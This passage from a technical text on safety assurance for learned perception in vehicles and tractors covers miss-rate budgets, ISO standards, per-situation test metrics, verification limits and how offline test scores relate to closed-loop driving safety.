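The binomial formula assumes that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Pai concedes that this assumption is false for video, because successive frames are very similar.

Suppose that 1 approach in 1,000 takes place with low sun behind the sign, and that the network then misses half the frames. In all other approaches it misses slightly under a tenth, so the average stays at 0.1. Even if the frames within each approach are independent, the result changes considerably:

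| Type of approach | Share of approaches | Miss rate per frame | Failures if all approaches were of this type | Contribution to missed signs in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0996 | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| Low sun | 0.1% | 0.5 | 38.7% | 3.9 |
| Total | 100% | 0.1 | 0.044% | 4.4 |

The system now misses about 4.4 signs in 10,000, more than twice its budget, although the network still meets the requirement of 0.1. A random test set of 26,393 images would contain only about 26 with low sun, so the measured average would look fine. Testers would notice the problem only if they broke the results down by situation.

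The error can be much larger. If the network detected some signs in every frame and others in none, an average miss rate of 0.1 would mean 1,000 missed signs in 10,000. The error can also be in the opposite direction. A network that missed exactly every fourth frame would have a miss rate of 0.25, far above the limit, but it would miss only 3 frames in 12 and never fail to confirm a sign.

Pai defends the assumption in two ways. He says that he uses it only to write the requirements, and that testers must check them on real, correlated sequences. The requirements include the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, so a large enough test of whole approaches would reveal the low-sun problem. This part of the defence is sound, but it means that the figure of 0.1 cannot replace that test.

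He also argues that the per-frame requirements meet the budget by construction, because random behaviour lies between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. The low-sun example contradicts this, because that network meets the limit of 0.1 but still exceeds the budget. The limit is still a useful target for developers, who can check it after each round of training.

Simulations support a separate limit on how long misses may last. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while its perception dropped out at intervals. The car avoided more collisions as the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, but raising it further made no difference. The length of the dropouts had a much greater effect than the share of frames with a detection.

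### The same calculation for a car

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, worked in the opposite direction, from a detector's measured errors up to a crash probability. Their simulated car approaches a stationary car at up to 40 kilometres per hour. A neural network looks for the stationary car in laser scans ten times a second, and a tracker keeps it on record until the network has missed it 9 times in a row. The simulated car must then stop braking for about another half a second, or 5 frames, to crash. The researchers therefore count any 14 misses among the 55 frames of the longest approach as a crash. This is cautious, because two separate runs of 7 misses would not cause one.

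They took the miss rates from a public set of road scans and added a margin for sampling error:

| Scene | Scans | Measured miss rate | Upper bound | P(14 or more misses in 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 0.045 | 0.110 | 0.00206 |

Weighting by how often each type of scene occurs gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of it, although they make up only about 4% of driving. The detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in crowded scenes, but its upper bound was high because there were only 67 scans of them. Collecting more scans of crowded streets would therefore lower the estimated risk more than improving the network would.

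The final result is a crash probability of 0.00000022 per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, this amounts to one crash in about 126 hours of driving, a risk that is easy to underestimate when it is given per frame. The figure is an upper bound that assumes a stationary car at every junction.

Salay and colleagues also assume independent misses. They accept that this assumption suits typical cars but not unusual ones, because a network that misses an oddly shaped vehicle once will probably keep missing it. If 1 stationary car in 10,000 were of a kind that the network never detects, the crash probability per approach would double. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the limit of 9 plus 5 misses, but counts only misses within a defined region of the image.

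Other calculations lead to far stricter limits. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) used driving data from German motorways and found that the perception error rate must stay below 1 in 100,000 to limit collisions to one per million hours. An error rate is therefore meaningless unless we know what counts as an error and how many errors the rest of the machine can tolerate.

### Why integrity levels do not supply the number

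The ratings from A to D in ISO 26262 are integrity levels. Engineers find the level for each hazard in a table, using the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how easily people can avoid the harm. The partly blocked lane in BMW's example gets a B because the harm is of the highest severity and nobody can control the situation, but it rarely arises.

A rating of B prescribes methods but sets no limit on how often the system may fail to react. For the software that combines BMW's three sensor channels, the methods include automated code analysis and tests that run every line and branch. Werling and colleagues explain that there is no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. The standard does set numerical limits for random hardware failures at the higher ratings.

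The approach assumes that engineers can correct each error they find. They can correct a faulty line of code, but a detector will always miss somebody in some new combination of light, posture and background. Tests that run every line of a neural network's code also reveal little about which people the network will miss.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, links its four levels to failure rates. In BMW's example, one encounter every 50 hours and one permitted failure per 2 million encounters work out to 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. That rate is on the border between the two strictest levels of IEC 61508, whereas ISO 26262 gives the same hazard its second-lowest rating. The two differ partly because ISO 26262 builds in its own concept of tolerable risk and rates each hazard separately, while a comparison with human drivers depends on the total risk from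 all hazards.

The newer standards also lack a clear method for deriving component targets. Werling and colleagues find that ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level target down to the components but gives only vague guidance on how. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that this has already been done. Werling and colleagues propose that a future standard link the automotive safety integrity levels to failure probabilities, as IEC 61508 does for its own levels.

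### Parts rated as not safety-relevant

Below A, ISO 26262 has a rating called QM, for quality management, which requires only ordinary quality control. Engineers often treat parts with this rating as irrelevant to safety. Four Qualcomm engineers dispute that view in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, using the example of a car that steers itself on motorways while the driver supervises with hands off the wheel.

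The car's perception software decides whether the car is on a motorway. Suppose the car is on an ordinary road beside one, and the software mistakenly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-free driving, the driver accepts, and the car later leaves its lane and hits something. Nothing in the car has broken, and the driver may not know that the feature is unsuitable for that road. The harm could be severe, but the situation is uncommon and the driver can normally intervene, so the table gives QM. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because the harm is more than negligible and the driver cannot always prevent it.

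The argument's logic is sound, although it rests on hazard analysis rather than accident data. A QM rating means that the risk from a malfunction is rated low. It does not show that a working network's mistakes are harmless. For a driverless tractor or taxi, engineers also cannot lower a rating by assuming a driver will intervene.

The Qualcomm engineers then propose numerical requirements as a proof of concept. The software must identify the type of road correctly at least 99% of the time, be wrong no more than once in ten hours, and update its confidence at least five times a second. If each update counts as a decision, five updates a second add up to 180,000 decisions in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. The accuracy and error limits are compatible only if they count different things, such as single updates and whole episodes. A tester would need to know what each limit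 counts before using either as a pass mark.

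## Testing the learned component on its own

Testers check a detector offline by running it on images whose contents they already know. The work has seven steps:

1. Divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dusk.
2. Specify the data needed for each situation, then collect and label it.
3. Keep the test data away from the people who train the network.
4. Choose metrics that reflect how dangerous each error is, and set a pass mark.
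5. Run the tests and report the result for each situation.
6. Analyse the misses for common causes.
7. Retrain the network, or restrict the machine to situations in which it passed.

Hawkins (2025) works through most of these steps in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British Standards Institution. The example is a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

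### A worked example: stop signs

The car's safety analysis permits a certain number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins gives no figure for this, but derives three requirements on the detector from the analysis of the whole car:

- It must detect a stop sign in the right place in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- It must rarely report a stop sign where there is none.
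- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement is unclearly worded, but it presumably means that at least 99% of frames without a sign must produce no detection. At 10 frames a second, false detections in the remaining 1% would still occur about every ten seconds, so the car must not brake because of a single frame.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one pass mark, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. To calculate average precision, testers vary how confident the network must be before it reports a sign. Lowering this threshold finds more signs but produces more false detections. They plot precision (the share of reported signs that are real) against recall. The average precision is the area under the curve. A detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box closely enough.

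A detector can pass on a single figure and still breach one of the requirements. Suppose it finds 90% of the signs with no false detections, but can't find the rest at any threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, so it passes, but it misses 10% of the signs when the safety requirement allows 5%. Hawkins accepts that developers must justify the pass mark against all three requirements. Developers could avoid the problem by setting separate limits for recall within 80 metres, false detections and position.

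The situations combine six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden and how badly it is damaged. Each feature has three or four levels, which gives up to 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. Hawkins starts with about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. If they were spread evenly, each combination would have about 30 images, or less than one for each type of sign. The collection has too little heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images, using mathematical models for fog and generative AI for rain and glare. The results for those situations depend on how closely the synthetic conditions resemble real ones.

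The images also come from German roads, although the car will drive in Britain. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use, but other differences between countries may matter too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for a small network that classifies German traffic signs. It correctly classified 96% of German test images, 88% of Belgian ones and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers kept only sign types that the countries share.

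Hawkins describes three sets of data. Developers train many candidate networks on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. The best candidate's score is probably too high, because the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. People who took no part in development therefore create a separate verification set. Testers also have to put each drive entirely into one set, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

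The verification set includes extra images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, so the detector's overall score on this set does not estimate how often it will fail on the road. To estimate that rate, testers need enough images of each situation, which they can calculate using a bound such as Hoeffding's, and must weight each result by how often the car encounters that situation.

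Fog is particularly hard for this car's camera, and Hawkins requires the network to perform at least as well in fog as a competent human driver. When testers added more and more artificial haze to the images, the chosen network's score stayed at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. To turn this into a driving rule, engineers would have to work out what visibility in metres that level represents and how the car could measure it.

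If the network fails in thicker fog, the developers can collect more data, change the design or ask the vehicle team to restrict the car to lighter fog. If they study the misses in the verification set and collect similar images for retraining, that set becomes development data, and the testers need a new one for the next version.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

The specification sets out the process but leaves most of the numbers to the developer:

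| Subject | Required by ISO/PAS 8800 | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A link from each requirement on the AI system to a vehicle requirement or a possible cause of failure | The metric and the pass mark |
| Data | A managed life cycle for each dataset and an analysis of its gaps | The number of images and the range of conditions |
| Tests | Pass/fail criteria for every test case, and adequate coverage of the specified inputs | The number of tests and the division into situations |
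| Known weaknesses | A report to the vehicle team on inputs for which the system fails its requirements | The choice between retraining, redesign and restricted use |

ISO says in the introduction that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers instead have to argue that the risk is low enough in each project, and the University of York's AMLAS method offers a template for that argument. The specification also excludes hazard analysis and takes the component's target as given, so two developers could both follow it and set very different pass marks.

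According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, ISO 26262 applies to ordinary code that prepares the input, even when that code is part of an AI system.

Few firms seem to apply ISO/PAS 8800 formally. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026), in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, interviewed 18 safety engineers, researchers and other specialists, mostly from the car industry. Some knew the specification, but their companies generally had no formal process for following it. One interviewee called the relationship between standards and immature technology "a chicken and egg thing". No law requires companies to follow the specification, and a company that adapts to the first edition may have to change its process when ISO revises it.

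The interviewees also said that safety standards fit poorly with frequent software updates, and that the burden of verification leads some teams to take shortcuts. The study is a master's thesis and relies on what people said about their work. Eleven of the 18 interviewees worked in Sweden, so the findings may not apply to carmakers elsewhere. An earlier survey, *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), likewise found that the car industry had not yet adopted the data-driven, iterative processes in general AI standards.

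### Separate estimates for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose a way to keep a separate estimate of a component's performance for each situation and update it with field data. The assumptions in each component's contract give the probability of the current conditions, such as an 80% chance of rain, and the guarantees give the probability that the component will work correctly in each situation.

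The method uses subjective logic, a form of probability that records separately how much evidence is missing. If a detector has found r people in a situation and missed s, then:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
- estimated recall = belief + uncertainty / 2

With no data, the uncertainty is 1 and the last formula gives an estimate of 0.5, a neutral starting point that engineers can replace with a more cautious one. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimate approaches the observed recall.

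Field data may come from shadow mode, in which the vehicle records the component's output without acting on it. If the vehicle cannot identify the conditions with certainty, the method divides each observation among the possible situations. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it was raining, one missed person adds 0.8 to the misses in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather. Engineers can count a miss only if they have other evidence that a person was there.

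In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates converged on the true rates over 5,000 cycles and remained less certain for rare situations. Herd and colleagues then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on BDD100K, a public collection of road scenes with labels for weather and time of day. The results for people were:

| Situation | People present | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
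|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall of 0.65 describes performance on a clear day well but does not show the problem in fog. Herd and colleagues use the foggy situation as an example of one that needs more testing. The data already suggest that recall is lower in fog, since detecting 5 of 22 people gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.44, well below 0.65. The interval would be wider if the 22 people appeared in only a few images.

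CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs. The result is again 0.653, but its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the pooled figure. By the formula above, a test on about 1,150 people, instead of 24,650, would have this much uncertainty. The uncertainty is higher because some situations lack data and because there is doubt about how often each occurs. For bikes, cars and trucks, it was 15 to 25 times higher. The combined estimate represents the uncertainty more accurately than the pooled one, but engineers still have to look at the separate estimates to find the weakness in fog.

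Estimates for rare situations are sensitive to mislabelled weather. If 1% of the people seen on clear days were wrongly recorded as seen in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate for that situation would double to about 0.51, and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues' formula implies that such errors can create false confidence where data are scarce, although they conclude that the errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not have this effect.

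Each added condition also multiplies the number of situations, so many have hardly any data. Old observations count as much as new ones, so the estimates can lag behind a change in performance. The method gives no estimate for conditions that nobody listed, and a monitor has to recognise those on the road. Herd and colleagues tested only one component and left combining contracts across components, such as perception and planning, for future work.

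### Weighting misses by their consequences

The recall figures above give equal weight to a nearby pedestrian in full view and a distant one behind a parked car. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that recall and average precision are popular because they suit any detection task, and that for the same reason they cannot show whether a detector is good enough for driving.

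Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a miss by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. For a stationary object straight ahead, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Applied to a missed pedestrian, the formula gives:

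| Vehicle | Distance to pedestrian | Required braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 50 km/h | 200 m | 0.5 |
| Car at 50 km/h | 50 m | 2.1 |
| Car at 50 km/h | 10 m | 16.5 |
| Car at 120 km/h | 200 m | 2.9 |
| Tractor at 11 km/h | 10 m | 0.5 |

Kaul and colleagues treat a score under 2 as safe and one over 6 as an emergency, and cap the score at 10, roughly the limit for a car on a dry road. At 50 km/h, the car has plenty of time to detect a pedestrian 200 metres away but can no longer stop for one at 10 metres. Missing a pedestrian at 10 metres is no more urgent for the tractor than missing one at 200 metres is for the car, so a fixed distance limit would not suit both machines.

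The score for a miss is the highest braking demand while the miss lasts. If the detector misses a pedestrian at 200 metres and still has not detected them at 10 metres, the miss gets the maximum score. False detections have a separate score, which is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by how long the false detection lasts.

Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on two public datasets, considering only cars and trucks. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for critical errors. Ranking systems by the scores can reverse a ranking based on error counts. On one dataset, a system with about 10% fewer phantom cars than another would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking, because its phantoms lasted longer.

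Kaul and colleagues' filter for possible collisions ignores lanes and road boundaries. On the same dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path, and many were more than 20 metres to the side. They therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, but not to certify safety.

Testers who have access to the vehicle's planner can directly measure how detection errors affect driving decisions. They run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then compare the two planned paths. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes this as planner-centric evaluation. An error that removes a braking manoeuvre receives a large penalty, even if the same method gives no penalty to errors that leave the path unchanged. However, the scores may change whenever developers update the planner.

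Other metrics also account for likely harm. The metric in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) uses statistical models to estimate collision severity, treating pedestrians and cyclists separately from vehicles. The direction of a position error also matters, because a vehicle tends to stop safely short of an obstacle it places too close but may hit one it places too far away (*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, 2025).

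### Proofs about the network itself

Tests cover only the images that testers try, whereas formal verification is an attempt to prove a statement about every input in a defined set. A typical task is to determine whether varying the brightness of each pixel in one image by up to 2 levels out of 255 could change the network's output. The verification program either proves that it could not, finds an altered image that changes the output, or runs out of time.

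The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on shows how far these programs are from handling the detectors used in vehicles. Its YOLO task uses a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels, while the detector that Herd and colleagues tested uses images of 1,024 by 1,024, almost 390 times as many pixels. Another task uses a network with 138 million parameters, but in some of its questions only a single pixel can change.

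Even for small images, many correct answers remain unproved. One network, trained to make proofs easier, classified 83.5% of 32-by-32-pixel images correctly. The program could prove that the answer stayed correct under changes of up to 2 brightness levels for only 66.0%, and it reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 6.6%. A similar network classified 57.2% correctly, and the program could prove 35.5% for changes of up to 8 levels.

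*LipSSD* (2026) likewise finds that formal verification of object detectors is still limited in scope and cannot yet be applied to large models. It also describes a statistical alternative, median smoothing, which guarantees that a detector's boxes and labels remain stable when the image changes slightly.

These proofs are also narrow. A proof that a network still detects a standing person when the brightness changes slightly does not cover the same person crouching. One competition task deals with camera movement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second network generates road images from a chosen distance to the car ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. A proof can then cover a range of distances and surroundings, but only for generated images of at most 64 by 64 pixels.

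Verification programs can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports faults in the design and code of earlier programs meant to guarantee robustness. Many assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold on the vehicle's hardware.

For a full-sized detector, developers must therefore rely mainly on robustness tests such as Hawkins's haze test, which work for networks of any size but prove nothing about untested images. Formal proofs are more practical for small networks with few inputs, such as the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 neurons and five inputs. A small network that adjusts a tractor's steering from a few position measurements could be a realistic candidate for formal proof, even though the tractor's person detector is not.

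## Checking whether component results predict vehicle behaviour

Offline tests don't require running the vehicle, but a good score is evidence of safety only if networks that do well on fixed images also drive more safely. Researchers check this by testing the same network first offline and then in a closed loop, where its output steers the car and so affects the next image.

### The first comparisons

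Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, studied two public networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, which turn camera images into steering angles. They generated 50 random simulator drives with varied roads, traffic and weather. In the offline test, the simulator's autopilot drove each route with full knowledge of the road, and the networks predicted steering angles from the recorded images. A network failed if its average error reached 2.5°. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and failed if the car strayed about a metre from the centre of its lane.

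A later paper by the same team, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), used 90 drives and added a third network, Komanda.

| Study | Network | Drives | Failed in closed loop | Of these, passed offline | Failed offline only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Autumn | 50 | 46 | 22 | 0 |
| 2019 | Chauffeur | 50 | 41 | 17 | 0 |
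| 2021 | Autumn | 90 | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| 2021 | Chauffeur | 90 | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| 2021 | Komanda | 90 | 76 | 53 | 1 |

Large offline errors almost always coincided with a safety violation. The two exceptions were borderline cases on short roads, where the car had no time to drift further. The networks' high overall failure rate weakens this evidence, since they failed 83% of all drives in the later study. They had been trained on real images but were tested in simulated rain, snow and fog.

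The missed violations matter more. In the later study, between 53% and 79% of the drives that failed in closed loop had passed offline. The team also looked for conditions under which testers could trust the offline result and skip the closed-loop run, which could take up to half an hour. After more than 700 drives, their best rule predicted agreement between the offline and closed-loop results only 71% of the time.

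### How small steering errors add up

Suppose a car travels at 30 kilometres per hour and its front wheels point slightly the wrong way. Its sideways drift is roughly

y = (v × t)² × tan(e) / (2 × L)

where v is the speed, t the time, e the steering error and L the distance between the axles, here 2.8 metres. With an error of 1°, the drift depends on whether the error keeps the same direction or switches sides at every frame, 20 times a second:

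| Time | Drift, error always to the left | Drift, error alternating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| 2 seconds | 0.87 m | 0.02 m |
| 3 seconds | 1.95 m | 0.03 m |

The average error is 1° in both cases, so both pass the offline test, but a constant error takes the car out of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues show a drive like this, where the error stayed below 1° in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. A tractor moving at 3 metres per second would drift only about 25 centimetres in 3 seconds, but that could put a wheel on a row of seedlings.

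The formula also suggests that the 2.5° limit was lenient. The team chose it as the error that moves a car 1 metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. That is right for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course, but if the front wheels are 2.5° off, the car follows a curve and drifts almost 4 metres in the same time. The team reports that halving the limit changed the counts but not the conclusion.

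A good network detects when the car is off centre and steers it back. Suppose it steers back by 2° for every metre of drift and straightens up as the car returns. A constant steering error of 1° then leaves the car half a metre off centre, where the correction cancels the error. A network trained only on images taken with the car centred may not make this correction, and the car may keep drifting. TaxiNet was similarly less accurate away from the centre line.

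### A replication with a small physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, criticised the first study's method. The autopilot and the network followed different paths, so the offline images did not include those the network received before the car left the lane. The first study also averaged the error over each drive. A network that steers 5° wrong for 3 seconds of a 30-second drive and 0.5° wrong for the rest has an average error of 0.95° and passes. The three researchers also criticised the first team for matching simulated images to real ones by steering angle, although the images looked quite different.

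Stocco and colleagues retrained two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, for a remote-controlled car and a simulated copy of it. The car drove at up to 5 kilometres per hour around an 11-metre track printed on a mat. The training data included recoveries from near the edge of the track. To make the networks fail, the researchers corrupted the camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects.

For each network, they compared 18 failed drives with 18 normal ones. In the failed drives, they measured the error only over the 3 seconds before the car left the track. They took the correct steering angle for each frame from the most similar-looking training image.

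| Setting | Network | Agreement | Failures missed offline | False alarms offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Autumn | 94% | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulated | Chauffeur | 100% | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Physical | Autumn | 83% | 2 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Physical | Chauffeur | 86% | 0 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The researchers examined Autumn's four false alarms and found that the network drove differently from the human, but not badly. In one case, it turned into a bend a few frames early. When they averaged over whole drives, as the first study had done, the offline test again missed many failures.

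They conclude that the two kinds of test agree if testers use the moments before a failure, similar-looking images and accurate labels. But testers cannot select the moments before a failure until a closed-loop test has produced one. The result therefore shows that offline errors can explain a known failure, which is easier than predicting an unknown one. All the failed drives had corrupted images and all the normal drives had clean ones, so the offline test only had to distinguish corrupted images from clean ones. Both studies can be right, because large errors usually occur just before a car leaves its lane but often do not show up in an average over images from another driver's trip.

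### Newer scores for planners

Developers of planners traditionally measure how far a planned path lies from the path a human driver took. This penalises a planner for passing a parked van on a different but equally safe line. Newer benchmarks instead check whether the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. NAVSIM, for example, scores 4-second paths on recorded scenes.

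*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short simulated routes. The combined NAVSIM score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone but only 0.45 for avoiding collisions. One reason for the low collision correlation is that all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so they differed little. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only eight planners. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 0.98 for the combined score and about −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions.

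Bench2Drive's driving score is also a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and hitting a pedestrian halves the score. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore scores the same as one that drives half the route without incident and stops. An offline score can predict the driving score well without predicting collisions.

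The planner SafeDrive had the best NAVSIM safety scores but ranked fifth in closed-loop testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. This explanation is doubtful, because they also state that slow driving is reported separately in the version of the driving score they used.

A planner with better collision scores on recorded traffic can drive worse in closed-loop tests. *iPad* (2025) found this pattern when it tested 20 training stages of each of two versions of one planner. The paper suggests this happens because recorded traffic does not react. If a planner cuts in closely, the recorded car behind keeps to its path and the manoeuvre looks safe, whereas a simulated driver may brake or swerve.

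In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) account for drift by scoring a planner in two stages. They first score its 4-second path from a recorded scene. They then show it prepared images from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human driver's path and score what it does from there, giving the most weight to positions close to where its first path ended. Across 83 planners, adding the second stage raised the correlation with closed-loop scores from 0.83 to 0.89. Distance from the human path had almost no correlation with those scores. The planners in this comparison received the true positions of other road users, so the result does not show how well the method predicts failures caused by misread images.

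Offline error tracks closed-loop failures more consistently when the models differ only in scale. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), which reports work at Waymo, found that as one family of models received more training compute, closed-loop failures fell along a similar curve to offline error. These failures included collisions and driving much further or less far than the human driver did. Models of different designs can rank differently offline and in closed loop. Of five end-to-end models in *DriveE2E* (2025), the best offline was not the best in closed loop, although the worst offline was also the worst in closed loop.

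### Scores for detection and prediction

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* restates a comparison of detector scores with a safety outcome, the rate of simulated collisions. Mean average precision had an absolute correlation of 0.70 with the collision rate. The correlation rose to 0.93 for a score that also checks whether the reported box covers the whole object as seen from the car and places it no further away than it really is. The researchers who made the comparison also designed this score, so an independent test would be valuable.

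The link between component results and driving is weaker for prediction models. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) connected several prediction models to two planners and found that more accurate predictions did not always improve driving. Models with up to 86% fewer parameters sometimes did as well or better. Benchmarks score a single prediction for each road user, but a planner receives new predictions continuously. If these change abruptly from one to the next, they can disturb the planner's driving even when each is fairly accurate.

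### Errors that the rest of the car absorbs or amplifies

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, measured how often errors in one module of a simulated driving system caused the whole system to fail. Most small errors did not lead to a failure. Prediction errors of 0.1 metres caused system failure in about 1% of cases, and errors of 1 metre in 45%. Planning errors caused it in 3% of cases at 0.1 metres and 31% at 0.5 metres.

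Other errors have worse effects as they pass through the system. In highway simulations in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the car reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. In an example from *EPSM*, a detector misses the only vehicle on a collision course but still scores between 0.76 and 0.93 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

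Detection scores also do not show whether a planner responds to the objects detected. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that 71% to 85% of collisions in the end-to-end planners it studied involved objects the system had already detected.

### When every part works and the machine is still unsafe

Suppose a worker walks up to a stopped tractor and kneels beside the planter, out of the cameras' view. The detector correctly reports nobody in view, so the planning software restarts the tractor, as required, and the planter hits the worker. Both components are reliable, but the machine is unsafe because its specification doesn't account for people the cameras can't see.

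System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps engineers find such cases by treating safety as a problem of control:

1. They list the accidents to prevent and the hazards behind them, and turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the tractor must not move while somebody may be near the planter".
2. They draw a diagram of which part commands which, and what information each part receives.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to mistime it or to end it too early or too late.
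4. They look for causes. Here, "nobody in view" and "nobody there" reach the planner as the same message.

The remedy is to change the restart rule, for example by requiring somebody to confirm that the area is clear. A better detector would not help, because the worker is out of view.

Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, gives the example of a road vehicle whose perception module labels a pedestrian as a shadow because of glare. The planner then drives into the pedestrian because it is designed to drive through shadows. Shin argues that perception will never be perfect, so the planner should also receive the uncertainty of each label and respond safely when it is high. This works only if the network assigns high uncertainty to its wrong labels.

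### Injecting faults between modules

STPA identifies possible causes of accidents but does not measure whether the system can cope with them. In June 2026, Shin proposed turning those causes into simulated tests. Testers intercept a message between two modules and alter it, for instance by deleting a pedestrian from the list of objects between the second and third seconds of a drive. They then compare the result with the same drive without the fault:

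| Result | Shin's term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, throttle and braking never change in any drive | Equivalent | The system probably masks the fault |
| The commands change, but the safety outcome does not | Weakly killed | The system coped with the fault in that drive |
| The car breaks a safety constraint that it otherwise kept | Strongly killed | The system did not contain the fault |

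The terms come from mutation testing, in which programmers plant faults in software to see whether their tests detect them. Shin likewise aims mainly to judge the set of test drives. If a fault can change the car's commands, an adequate set must contain at least one drive in which that fault leads to a violation.

A well-designed car might respond to missing data by slowing down and never hit anyone. Because its commands change, Shin's rule would keep requiring a drive that ends in a violation, although none may exist. Engineers who want to know whether the car contains faults should count repeated safe responses in difficult drives as evidence in its favour.

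Shin's paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It leaves open whether drives that expose simple faults in one message also expose the more complicated faults of real systems. Results in *MoDitector* suggest they may not. Two existing search methods found 98 and 265 failures in its test system, and the researchers could not attribute 47 and 190 of these, respectively, to an error in one module alone.

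### Measuring the link on one's own system

No published correlation tells a developer how well an offline score predicts the safety of a different machine. Developers can measure this themselves:

1. **Choose a safety outcome.** For a tractor this could be whether it stops at least a metre from a person. Keep progress and comfort out of it, and fix the limit before seeing any results.
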